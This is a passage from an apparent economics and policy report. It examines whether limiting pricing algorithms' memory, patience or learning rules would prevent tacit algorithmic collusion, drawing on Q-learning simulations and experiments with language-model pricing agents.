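| Seller charges 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Seller charges 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so two sellers who understood the game would both charge 0.50. Each agent, however, has only an estimate of what each of the two prices earns, and it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged. In this example, it also ignores future profit.

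The table below works through one cycle with a learning rate of 0.05. The starting estimates are illustrative.

| Period | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards (high / low) | B's estimates afterwards (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 / 0.990 | 1.000 / 0.975 |
| 1 | Low (exploring) | High | 1.000 / 1.003 | 0.950 / 0.975 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 1.000 / 0.984 | 0.950 / 0.958 |
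| 3 | High | Low | 0.950 / 0.984 | 0.950 / 0.972 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0.950 / 0.966 | 0.950 / 0.955 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.950 / 0.949 | 0.950 / 0.938 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.953 / 0.949 | 0.953 / 0.938 |

Before the cycle begins, both agents charge the high price and earn 1 each, which keeps their estimates for that price near 1. Then A explores the low price and earns 1.25, which makes the low price look better. B earns nothing in that period, so its estimate for the high price falls and it switches too. Both then earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price start to fall. In period 3, A alone returns to the high price, earns nothing and drops it again. After period 5, both agents' estimates for the low price are below 0.950, and they return to the high price together.

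Both agents are misled by their estimate of what the high price earns. It earns nothing against a rival charging 0.50, but the estimate stays at 0.950 because the agents gathered most of their evidence about the high price while both were charging it. They collect no new evidence about it while both charge the low price. Both then raise their prices at the same time because of the same mistaken estimate, which looks like a cartel recovering from a price war.

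An agent that explored more would correct the mistake. During the low-price phase it would often try the high price, earn nothing, and lower its estimate for that price. But researchers typically set the exploration rate at 10 percent or less. With two prices and a rate of 10 percent, an agent picks the price with the lower estimate in only one period out of 20, and the low-price phase is usually over before that happens.

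Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much exploration it takes to rule out coupling in a similar game. Two players each have two dollars, which they can keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Each does better by keeping the money, but both do better if both invest. If the agents learn in very small steps from identical starting estimates, coupling is possible only when the exploration rate is below

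$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

For *g* = 1.8 the threshold is two-thirds, so agents would have to choose at random most of the time to be sure of avoiding coupling. When they choose at random the usual 10 percent of the time, coupling is possible for any *g* above about 1.1. Whether it occurs depends on the starting estimates, since some still lead both agents to keep their money. Simulations without these simplifications also produced cycles when *g* was large, and the agents spent most of their time investing.

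This helps explain why Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents priced competitively. Early on, the agents chose prices at random often enough to learn what a high price earns against a cheaper rival. Calvano and colleagues attribute coupling to limited exploration and inflated starting estimates, which the simulations of the investment game used.

This distinction gives a regulator only limited reassurance. A rule that only removed memory would still let a firm explore as little as it can, and the firm has good reason to do so because random prices cost it money. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) also reports that apparent collusion can emerge quickly among memoryless agents, and attributes it to simultaneous experiments and slow learning. However, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, find that coupling disappears when sellers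 reprice at different times.

### When a shorter memory makes collusion sturdier

A regulator might restrict an agent's memory only partly, letting it remember its own last price but not its rival's. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this restriction in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* and found that it can backfire.

They tested it at eight cost levels. With a full one-period memory, each agent's table had 400 rows, and the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87 after training but collapsed when agents were paired with new partners. With only its own last price as the state, an agent had 20 rows, one for each available price. The index was then high only at the higher cost levels, so the limit did reduce high prices at the others. But where prices remained high, they were just as high with a partner the agent had not trained with, and they were still high after a restart from random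 prices.

This is more worrying in the high-cost settings, where random pricing can't explain a high index. All eight cost levels used the same price list, so at high costs the competitive price was in the upper part of the list, and agents choosing prices at random would have earned less than the competitive profit.

Eschenbaum and colleagues explain that a smaller table leaves less room for overfitting. With only 20 rows, the agent has to learn a simpler pattern, which is more likely to work with other agents. When the restricted agents kept learning after they changed partners, the index fell, so a firm that wanted high prices would do better to train its agent in advance and then stop its learning.

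Authorities should therefore look for firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that this may be the main danger, for example if firms agree on what goes into the state and then train their algorithms separately. A law that required every seller to use the same short memory could have the same effect as such an agreement. The evidence comes from one simulated market and one learning method, but it is a good reason not to assume that less memory always means less collusion.

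### What a seller loses by forgetting

None of these experiments measures how much a memory limit would harm an honest seller. The harm depends on what the agent has to forget.

Much of the information a seller needs is about the present. Chica and colleagues' general model separates the current level of demand or costs from last period's prices, and a law could make the same distinction. Without past prices, a hotel's agent would still see how many rooms are left, and a trading agent would still see how much of an order remains to be filled.

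Past demand is harder to deal with. The agents in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) do not need it to predict current demand, because each period's demand is independent of the last and they observe it before choosing a price. Adding past demand to the state did not affect whether the agents colluded, although it changed the pattern of prices when they gave a lot of weight to the future. That suggests a law could let sellers keep records of demand. In most real markets demand persists, and a seller that ignored yesterday's sales would be slow to notice a busy week. But yesterday's sales also depend on what rivals charged, so an agent that remembers them could detect a rival's price cut indirectly.

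Forgetting past prices hurts an agent most directly when a rival's costs change. Suppose a rival's costs fall and it lowers its price permanently. An agent with one period of memory sees the new price and moves to a different row of its table, where it may already have learned a good response. A memoryless agent has to wait for its estimates to change. With a learning rate of 0.15, an old estimate's weight falls to about a tenth after 14 updates. With 15 prices and 10 percent exploration, an agent tries each price it does not currently favor about once every 150 periods, so 14 updates take roughly 2,100 periods, or almost three months for a seller that reprices every hour.

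The loss in each of those periods may be small. In the earlier example, a seller that failed to respond to a rival's lower price lost about 2 percent of its profit. A memoryless agent also has only 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375. In a market where costs and demand rarely change, it might well find a good price sooner than one that remembers past prices.

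## Making agents short-sighted

An agent that remembers past prices can punish a price cut, but the punishment comes after the profit from the cut. If the agent that cuts gives no weight to later profit, the punishment cannot affect its choice. A regulator could therefore cap agents' discount factor, the weight they give to later profit, without limiting their memory. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) lists the discount factor among the settings that existing methods for reducing collusion adjust.

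### How patient a seller has to be

In Harrington's two-price market, the trigger strategy needed a discount factor of at least one half. The same calculation works for any market. Let π_c be a seller's profit per period at the collusive price, π_d its profit in the period when it makes the best possible cut, and π_n its profit at the competitive price, which both sellers charge forever after a cut. Cutting doesn't pay if

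$$\frac{\pi_c}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi_d + \frac{\delta\,\pi_n}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the threshold:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_d-\pi_c}{\pi_d-\pi_n}.$$

The numerator is the gain from cutting, and the denominator is how far the cutter's profit then falls when the punishment begins.

In the standard market, each seller earns 0.3375 at the monopoly price of 1.925. If one seller cuts its price, its best choice is about 1.66, which earns it 0.4117 for that period. The competitive profit is 0.2230, so the threshold is (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2230), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40 percent.

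Lower prices need less patience, because there is less to gain by undercutting them:

| Price charged by both | Profit per seller | Profit from the best cut | Lowest discount factor that sustains it | Index by profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.254 | 0.256 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.321 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.24 | 0.865 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.39 | 1 |

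A cap just below 0.39 would therefore achieve very little. With a discount factor of 0.35, the trigger strategy can still sustain a price of about 1.88, at which the sellers earn 99 percent of the extra profit from monopoly. To rule out even a price of 1.55, the cap would have to be below 0.06, and the agent would then almost ignore the future.

No real firm is anywhere near that impatient. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year and reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per period. A cap would make the software far more short-sighted than its owner, which gives the owner a reason to work around the cap.

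### Q-learning agents with lower discount factors

In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues varied the discount factor and held the other settings fixed. As they lowered it to 0.35, the profit index fell smoothly from above 0.80 to 0.16. The coarse price list alone can produce a score of 0.12 in this market, so agents with the 0.35 discount factor were pricing almost competitively.

The trigger strategy could have sustained nearly the full monopoly profit at 0.35, so as the discount factor fell, these agents stopped colluding well before collusion became impossible in theory. One likely reason is that their punishments are mild. Calvano and colleagues never saw a Q-learning agent use the trigger strategy. They explain that the agents explore at random so often that one would soon cut its price by accident and trap both in a long price war. Instead, the agents returned to high prices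 within a few periods, and such a short punishment deters only a more patient seller. If competitive pricing lasts just one period after a cut, sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of 0.65 rather than 0.39.

When the discount factor fell below 0.35, the index rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that lowering the discount factor also affects learning. The formula that updates the agent's table includes the discount factor, δ, and gives new evidence a weight of roughly α(1 − δ) relative to old, where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.15, that weight is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.0975 at 0.35. At the lower discount factor, the agent's estimates therefore swing with whatever the rival tried most recently. The index also declined when the discount factor came very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.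 Changing the discount factor therefore changes how well the agent learns as well as how far ahead it looks, and part of the fall in prices may come from worse learning.

### Language models told to ignore the future

Designers can tell a language model in plain words how much weight to give future profit. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put pairs of language models in the standard market. They prompted each model to maximize discounted profit and gave it a discount factor. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The main experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, with ten runs per pairing, and a smaller check used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini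 with five.

| Discount factors in the prompts | DeepSeek-R1: average price | GPT-5-mini: average price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.80 (22% above competitive) | 2.31 (57% above) |
| 0.95 and 0 | 1.62 (10% above) | 2.00 (36% above) |
| 0 and 0 | 1.47 (competitive) | 1.05 (29% below) |

The DeepSeek results appear to fit the theory. Patient pairs charged high prices, and their written explanations often mentioned avoiding a price war. Pairs told to ignore the future charged the competitive price. But Keppo and colleagues tested no discount factors between 0 and 0.95, so the experiment doesn't show where collusion stops or whether it stops near the theoretical threshold.

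The experiment by Keppo and colleagues also tests an instruction rather than a training objective. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero has no estimate of future profit to act on, but a language model given that discount factor in its prompt still has everything it learned about pricing and may follow the instruction loosely. In one mixed run that they describe in detail, the patient DeepSeek agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. A seller that cared only about the current round would have charged about 1.55. The short-sighted agent's deviation from that price was small, costing it only about 1 percent of its profit, but it was toward higher prices.

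GPT-5-mini followed the instruction much less sensibly. Two sellers charging 1.05 earn about 0.023 each, a tenth of the competitive profit. If either had maximized its current profit, it would have raised its price to about 1.33 and earned more than three times as much. The low prices in those runs are therefore a pricing mistake that happens to benefit buyers, and an honest firm could not accept them. The patient pairs also priced badly. They charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that they earned barely more than they would have by competing.

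Other experiments give more reason to doubt that instructions about the time horizon prevent high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that the high prices Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found with GPT-4 in a similar market persisted when the prompt told the agents to discount the future. Garra tested a later DeepSeek model with two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. One stressed that agents should not undermine profitability, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that a lower price sells more. Average prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second, although a rule about the stated horizon would treat the two prompts the same.

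### High prices that need no patience

A cap on the discount factor works by making threats ineffective, so it doesn't prevent high prices that don't depend on threats. Agents with a discount factor of zero can still learn to charge high prices if they update only from the profits they actually earned, as Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled agents did. The lucky path that Chica and colleagues describe, on which agents never try undercutting, doesn't require patience either.

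A shorter horizon may still make such episodes briefer. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies memoryless agents whose high prices eventually collapse. In a two-choice game where undercutting pays only slightly more than cooperating, raising the discount factor delayed the collapse. The delay was modest at a learning rate of 0.05 and large at 0.15. Capping the discount factor should therefore make prices collapse sooner, especially for agents that learn quickly.

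### What a short horizon costs an honest seller

Making agents short-sighted has more drawbacks than are visible in the standard market. Sellers there have unlimited supply and no loyal customers, and today's price affects tomorrow's profit only through the rival's response, so a seller that ignores the future loses only the chance to collude.

Most businesses need to plan ahead, and a short-sighted agent does this badly. Suppose a hotel has one room left for tomorrow night. A customer offers 100 today, and there is an 80 percent chance that somebody will pay 150 tomorrow. Waiting is worth 120 on average, so the hotel should wait. An agent with a discount factor of 0.39 values waiting at only 47, so it sells the room today, and a guest who needs it tomorrow and would have paid more finds the hotel full. The same agent would sell seasonal stock too early and too cheaply.

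Winning customers is even harder for such an agent. If an introductory discount costs a shop 10 per customer and brings in 3 a month afterwards, it pays for itself in four months. But with a monthly discount factor of 0.39, the agent values all that future profit at less than 2, so it never offers the discount. Buyers also lose, because short-sighted sellers have no reason to cut prices to build a customer base. None of these experiments measured such losses, which would differ greatly between a petrol station and an airline.

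A firm could avoid some of the damage by estimating the value of its stock separately. If the hotel's software counts the last room as costing 120, the value given up by selling it today, then even an agent that looks only at current profit will turn down an offer of 100. The agent can plan its stock this way without predicting how rivals will react to its prices. But the authority would have to trust the firm's estimate, and an inflated one raises prices. In the standard market, two completely short-sighted agents given a unit cost of 1.53 instead of 1 will settle at 1.925, the monopoly price. Each firm would have some reason to inflate its estimate even without an agreement, since the rival's agent responds to a higher price by raising its own.

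### Whether firms would comply

A firm has little reason to make its agent short-sighted voluntarily. In the mixed DeepSeek run, the demand formula implies that the short-sighted agent earned about 0.30 per round and its patient rival about 0.26. Both earned more than the competitive 0.22, so the short-sighted firm would not be vulnerable to its rival. However, two patient agents earned about 0.33 each.

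Keppo and colleagues conclude that regulators need not make every seller short-sighted, because a difference in time horizons is enough to disrupt coordination. They suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give competing pricing systems the same objectives. The GPT-5-mini results make that conclusion hard to rely on. Mixed pairs charged less than patient pairs, but their average price of 2.00 was still above the monopoly price.

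Checking compliance would be easy for a Q-learning agent, because its discount factor is a single number in the code. A language model's horizon is set by a line of text that the firm can change at any time. Keppo and colleagues make the same point about prompts that forbid collusion, which they consider impractical to monitor at present. Some learning methods have no discount factor to cap. The actor-critic agents in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* learned to maximize average profit per period, which gives distant periods the same weight as the current one. A law that caps discount factors would have to prohibit that objective separately.

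Even if pricing software fully complies with a requirement to be short-sighted, the firm using it is as patient as before. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) show in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* how a firm can use that patience. In their model, two firms each choose between a high and a low price, and the low price always earns more in the current period. Each firm's program charges the high price with some probability, which it keeps adjusting in whichever direction raises current profit. These programs are entirely short-sighted, and they always end up at the competitive price. The firms control only how fast their programs learn, but they care about all the profit earned along the way.

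If a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival's price is high than when it is low, each firm wants the fastest program so that it can undercut first. If it gains more when the rival's price is low, a firm whose program cuts quickly also makes the rival's program cut faster, which ends the period of high prices sooner. Both firms then choose slow programs, provided each loses enough when its rival follows. The standard market fits this second case when sellers can charge only 1.473 or 1.925, because switching to the lower price gains 0.03 against a rival at 1.925 and 0.105 against one at 1.473.

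Firms choose slower programs in direct proportion to their patience. In the numerical example from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, both programs start with a 90 percent chance of charging the high price. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the firms choose speeds at which prices take about 50 years to become fully competitive. That number should not be taken literally, since the model has no entry, no changes in cost and no chance to reset the program. But the example does show that a test of where the software eventually settles could pass programs that keep prices high for as long as matters in practice.

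Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that authorities examine how firms choose their agents' learning speed. Proving a bad motive would be difficult, because an honest seller also has a reason to choose slow learning, which keeps the agent from overreacting to a few unusual days of sales.

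## Learning from the prices an agent did not charge

Agents that have no memory and ignore the future can still charge high prices, because their estimates of what other prices would earn are out of date. A designer could correct this by having the agent update its estimates for all its prices every period, including the ones it didn't charge. With this method, called counterfactual updating, an agent can learn that undercutting is profitable without trying it.

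### The two rules by hand

For an agent with no memory and no interest in future profit, the Q-learning formula becomes much simpler. If the agent charged *p* and its rival charged *r*, realized-payoff updating revises one estimate and leaves the others alone:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(p) + \alpha\,\pi(p,r)$$

Counterfactual updating applies the same formula to every available price *x*, holding the rival's price at *r*:

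$$Q_{\text{new}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(x) + \alpha\,\pi(x,r) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The agent earned π(*p*, *r*), but it has to calculate the profit it would have earned at every other price. To do that exactly, it needs to know its rival's price, its own costs and how buyers respond to prices.

The two-price game from Banchio and Mantegazza shows the effect of learning from prices an agent did not charge. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Suppose both agents have a learning rate of 0.2 and start with illustrative estimates of 0.95 for the high price and 0.80 for the low one.

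| Period | Realized-payoff agents charge | Their estimates afterwards (high / low) | Counterfactual agents charge | Their estimates afterwards (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.950 / 0.800 | | 0.950 / 0.800 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.960 / 0.800 | 2 | 0.960 / 0.890 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.968 / 0.800 | 2 | 0.968 / 0.962 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.974 / 0.800 | 2 | 0.974 / 1.020 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.980 / 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.780 / 0.941 |
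| 5 | 2 | 0.984 / 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.624 / 0.878 |

The realized-payoff agents underestimate the low price, which would earn 1.25 against a rival charging 2. Because they don't charge it, their estimate stays at 0.80, and they keep charging 2 until one of them explores. The counterfactual agents credit the low price with 1.25 in each of the first three periods, and both switch to it in period 4. After that, they also calculate that the high price would earn nothing, so its estimate keeps falling and they don't switch back. Banchio and Mantegazza show that counterfactual agents in this game end up at the low price whatever their starting estimates, which also rules out coupling.

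### Simulated prices under each rule

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared the rules in a market with 100 available prices. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply. Buyers want one unit in total, will pay up to 10 for it, and buy from the cheaper seller, splitting equally between the two if the prices match. The monopoly price is therefore 10. Because the price list is coarse, there are two competitive prices, 2.03 and 2.13.

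Neither agent stores past prices, gives weight to future profits or chooses prices at random. The agents explore only because the profit estimate for every price starts between 10 and 20, above any profit they could earn. When an agent charges a price, the estimate for that price falls, and eventually another price has a higher estimate.

With realized-payoff updating, the median price after 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. Agents choosing at random would have averaged about 5. A pair locks in at a price when both agents happen to charge it at the same time and each earns more than it estimates it would at any other price. In one run the agents matched prices 22 times before locking in at 8.89. Matching at a high price is more likely to lock a pair in, since each seller earns about 3.4 at 8.89 but only 0.5 at 3.

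With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs settled at a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods, compared with up to 4,600 periods for the realized-payoff agents. Asker and colleagues prove that if counterfactual agents that give no weight to future profits settle on constant prices, those prices are competitive, whatever the demand formula. Realized-payoff agents can settle on any price on the list, depending on their starting estimates.

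Few real sellers know their demand formula, so the experimenters also tested agents that know only that demand falls as price rises. Suppose such an agent charges 6 and sells nothing. It can infer that it would have sold nothing at 7 or 8 either, so it lowers its estimates for those prices too. If it sells one unit at 6, it can infer that it would have sold at least one at 5, so it raises its estimate for 5 if that was too low. The agent needs only its own sales and costs to do this. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) reports a median price of 2.13 and a highest price of 3.84 for these agents.

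If both sellers charge 6 and each sells half a unit, the agent infers that it would have sold at least half a unit at 5.90, but not that it would have taken the whole market. Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering the inflated starting estimates for high prices, so it might be smaller if those estimates were more realistic. In a version with logit demand, the median price was 2.89, not far above the competitive price of 2.53, but at least one run ended at 9.60.

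### Dealers that never learn to undercut

Updating on realized payoffs works even worse when profits depend on luck. *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) studies market makers, dealers who post prices at which they will buy an asset (the bid) and sell it (the ask). Other traders pay the difference, called the spread, to trade immediately.

Each day in the simulation, the asset is worth either 102 or 98 with equal probability, and one trader arrives. Three times in ten, the trader knows the value and trades only if the quotes allow a profit. An uninformed trader buys or sells at random. At the competitive ask of 100.60, a dealer's losses to informed buyers cancel its gains from uninformed buyers on average. The competitive bid is 99.40.

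Guarino and colleagues simulated two Q-learning dealers that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. The dealers chose from 71 ask prices and 71 bid prices. Each version of the simulation was run 1,000 times, for a million days each time.

| Dealers | Average ask | Average bid | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 100.60 | 99.40 | 1.20 |
| Realized-payoff updating | 102.00 | 98.00 | 4.00 |
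| Realized-payoff updating, at least half of quotes random | 100.92 | 99.07 | 1.85 |
| Counterfactual updating | about 100.7 | about 99.3 | about 1.4 |

The dealers that learned from realized payoffs ended up with more than three times the competitive spread, so wide that informed traders could no longer profit. Either dealer could have nearly doubled its average profit by quoting slightly less than 102, but neither learned to.

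For example, an ask of 101 earns a dealer 0.20 a day on average if it is the best ask in the market, but the dealer loses 1 whenever it sells an asset worth 102. If the dealer starts with an accurate estimate of 0.20 and has a learning rate of 0.1, two such losses in a row push the estimate below zero. The dealer then avoids that ask, because asks of 102 or more never lose money and their estimates never become negative. Guarino and colleagues prove that without exploration this eventually happens to every ask below 102.

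The dealers quote wide spreads without coordinating. A single learning dealer, facing a rival that always quoted 101 and 99, also quoted a wider spread and sold nothing, although it could have undercut the rival and taken all the trade. An authority looking for collusion among such dealers would find none, but traders would still pay the wide spread.

When a counterfactual dealer sells at 100, the buyer would also have paid any lower price, so the dealer revises its estimates for all lower asks. It also observes the best quotes in the market, so if a rival makes the sale, it can calculate what it would have earned by undercutting. The sellers that had only the information that demand slopes downward could not do this. The dealers do not need to estimate how many traders are informed.

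The dealers' quotes were practically competitive. Prices in this market move in steps of 0.05, and 100.70 is still an equilibrium ask, so the remaining difference from 100.60 is mostly due to these steps. In these runs, the dealers counted hypothetical profits at 60 percent of their value. The proof that quotes become competitive requires more than 50 percent, because a dealer that shares its trade with one rival can only about double its profit by undercutting slightly.

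### Whether more exploration would be enough

An agent could also correct its old estimates by trying more prices. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin had Q-learning agents buy and sell electricity using fleets of household batteries. The agents learned only from past prices and profits, and they reached seemingly collusive outcomes. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication.

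Abada and Lambin added another player that tried to maximize the public's benefit, but this did little to curb the agents' collusion. It was more promising to have a market participant steer the agents away from collusion while they were still learning, or to give each small battery owner a separate algorithm.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) tested exploration more directly in *Collusion by mistake*. They show that in a two-choice game, agents whose exploration fades too quickly can get stuck believing that cooperating pays more. In their simulations of a market where firms choose how much to produce, cooperation became less common as the final exploration rate rose from 0.1 to 10 percent.

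Asker and colleagues are more skeptical. They had agents choose some prices at random during the first 10,000 periods. In the version with the most experimentation, agents were still choosing at random 40 percent of the time when this phase ended, yet the median price fell only to 4.15, about twice the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless agents priced competitively when they explored at random. They attribute the high prices in Asker and colleagues' study to inflated starting estimates, and report that prices get closer to cost as random exploration plays a larger part.

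How exploration ends may explain some of this disagreement. *Less than meets the eye* points out that agents form their estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and keep those estimates after the experiments stop. In Asker and colleagues' market, a seller charging 6 against a rival that prices at random 40 percent of the time earns about 0.64 on average, even if the rival otherwise charges the competitive price, while charging 2.13 earns at most about 0.12. High prices are profitable while the rival is experimenting, but if both agents stop suddenly, they start from estimates that no longer apply. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, exploration faded gradually.

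The question remains open because *Less than meets the eye* also reports high prices in a memoryless version of the 2020 experiment, where Calvano and colleagues found almost none.

Exploration also reduces a seller's profit. In the standard test market, a seller facing a rival at the competitive price earns about 0.177 per period by choosing at random from the 15 prices, about a fifth less than the 0.223 it would earn at the best price. Experimenting 10 percent of the time therefore lowers its profit by about 2 percent, and experimenting 40 percent of the time lowers it by about 8 percent. Buyers lose too, because the random prices average 1.70. The risk is greater for a dealer, since 22 of the 71 asks in Guarino and colleagues' simulation lose money on average.

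A firm can experiment cheaply in a computer simulation, but the result depends on how well the simulation matches the real market. Learning from live sales is slow, and *Artificial Collusion* finds that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to the firm's objective. A rule that required enough exploration to correct every estimate could also take too long to satisfy.

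### Patient agents still charge high prices

Counterfactual updating is much less effective when agents take future profits into account. Asker and colleagues gave their agents a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-period memory, and reduced the list to 25 prices. The highest competitive price on that list is 2.51. The table gives median prices and, in brackets, the collusion index computed from prices.

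| What the agent learns from | No weight on future profit | Discount factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Realized profits only | 8.34 (0.79) | 10.00 (1.00) |
| Realized profits, and the knowledge that demand slopes downward | 2.13 (0) | 7.50 (0.67) |
| Exact profits for all prices | 2.13 (0) | 6.25 (0.50) |

With two sellers, no run with patient counterfactual agents ended below 5.01. Adding a third seller lowered their median to 3.34, but lowered the median for patient realized-payoff agents only to 9.17.

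Patience causes trouble because the agent has to estimate what would happen after a price it did not charge. The update for such a price *x* is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi(x,r) + \delta \max_{y} Q_{\text{old}}\big((x,r),y\big)\right]$$

The agent can calculate π(*x*, *r*) correctly, but the last term comes from the row for state (*x*, *r*), which the agent would have entered by charging *x*. If the agent rarely visits that state, the values in its row can be as outdated as the ones that counterfactual updating is supposed to correct.

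A small underestimate is enough to keep an agent from cutting its price. In the two-price game, charging 2 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. Undercutting earns 1.25 now, plus 0.95 times the best value in the next row. The agent will keep charging 2 if that value is below about 19.74, only 1.3 percent less than 20. A value that low may be correct, if the rival would punish a price cut, or it may be left over from early in training. To correct a leftover value, the agent would need experience, real or synthetic, of what follows a price cut.

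Calvano and colleagues interpret these high prices as genuine collusion. Asker and colleagues show that the prices are consistent with trigger-like punishment, but they examined responses to a forced price cut only for realized-payoff agents, so the collusion interpretation is untested.

Patient agents of both types were also rematched with new partners, in a related market with 15 prices where the competitive price is at most 2.57. Among agents that had trained together, the lower of the two sellers' prices averaged 9.08 with realized-payoff updating and 3.91 with counterfactual updating. With new partners and learning turned off, the averages were about 4.7 and 3.1. When agents with new partners kept learning for 10,000 periods and demand stayed the same, the averages were 6.29 and 3.66. Counterfactual updating therefore still lowers prices when agents meet new partners, but by less than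 the results from trained pairs suggest.

A regulator would probably have to combine counterfactual updating with a limit on the agent's patience to get fully competitive prices, and the limit would bring back the problems with stock and introductory discounts.

### Where the demand estimate comes from

Counterfactual updating, unlike a memory limit or a short horizon, can make software better at its legitimate job. In Asker and colleagues' market, a lone seller found its most profitable price after 50 periods with counterfactual updating and after 1,235 without it. They argue that real firms are unlikely to ignore such information entirely, since even a shopkeeper can guess what would have happened at another price.

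The simulated sellers receive the true demand formula, which a real firm has to estimate. Asker and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical studies of past sales or tests that offer different customers different prices. But they also cite work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which price experiments can make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, which leads to prices that are too high.

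Suppose two short-sighted agents in the standard test market calculate all their estimates from the demand formula, but use a μ of 0.35 instead of the correct 0.25, which overstates how different buyers find the products. Their prices will settle at about 1.61, where the collusion index is 0.31 by prices and 0.47 by profits. If their μ is too low, at 0.15, they will charge about 1.30 and earn 35 percent less than they would at the competitive price.

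Firms would quickly look for the cause of a 35 percent loss, but they have much less reason to correct the error that raises prices. If only one of the two sellers learned the true value, it could increase its profit by about 2 percent. If both did, each would lose about a fifth of its profit. An authority that required counterfactual updating would therefore have to check the demand estimate as well as the updating rule.

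The dealers avoid most of this problem because they need no estimate to infer that a buyer who accepts one price would accept a lower one. Regulators could require simple inferences like this more easily than a full demand model, although the results for patient sellers suggest that such inferences would achieve less.

### Why a firm might choose the worse learner

A firm may not want its agent to learn well if poor learning keeps prices high. Asker and colleagues compared the possible pairings of short-sighted agents in their main market. If both firms use realized-payoff updating, the average price is 8.12 and each firm earns about 3.06 per period. If either uses counterfactual updating, both charge 2.13 and earn about 0.06. A firm therefore never earns less by choosing realized-payoff updating, the worse learning method, whatever its rival chooses, and it can do so without any agreement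 between them.

With logit demand, a firm earns more with the worse learner, realized-payoff updating, whichever learner its rival uses. When one seller of each type competed, the realized-payoff seller's median price was 4.10 and the counterfactual seller's was 3.69, compared with 2.53 when both used counterfactual updating. At those medians, the realized-payoff seller earns about 0.34, a little more than the 0.27 it would earn if both used counterfactual updating. The counterfactual seller earns about 1.4, but would earn more than twice that if it also switched to realized-payoff updating.

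Abada and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, an actor-critic agent, which uses neural networks, consistently outperformed Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, so a firm using Q-learning had a reason to switch. They conclude that the choice of algorithm can lead to a competitive outcome, though collusion remains possible. They also suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of tacit collusion, but this would be hard to prove if the firm had just bought cheap software.

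A trading firm has a stronger incentive to use the better learner. A dealer that learns only from realized payoffs earns nothing against a competitor who quotes a fixed, generous spread, while one that learns from counterfactual payoffs can take that competitor's trade. Firms probably have the strongest incentive to keep a bad learner in markets with two or three sellers that all use one. To detect a bad learner, Asker and colleagues suggest checking the code for a demand model, or making small changes to the program's inputs and seeing how its prices respond.

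## Agents that cannot see rivals' prices

Counterfactual updating works best when an agent knows what its rival charged, but the same knowledge lets the agent notice and respond to a price cut. A regulator could instead prevent agents from seeing their rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay recommended in 2023 that authorities prohibit algorithms from basing prices on competitors' prices. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) doubt that this would be enough, because sellers that know nothing about each other can still end up charging high prices.

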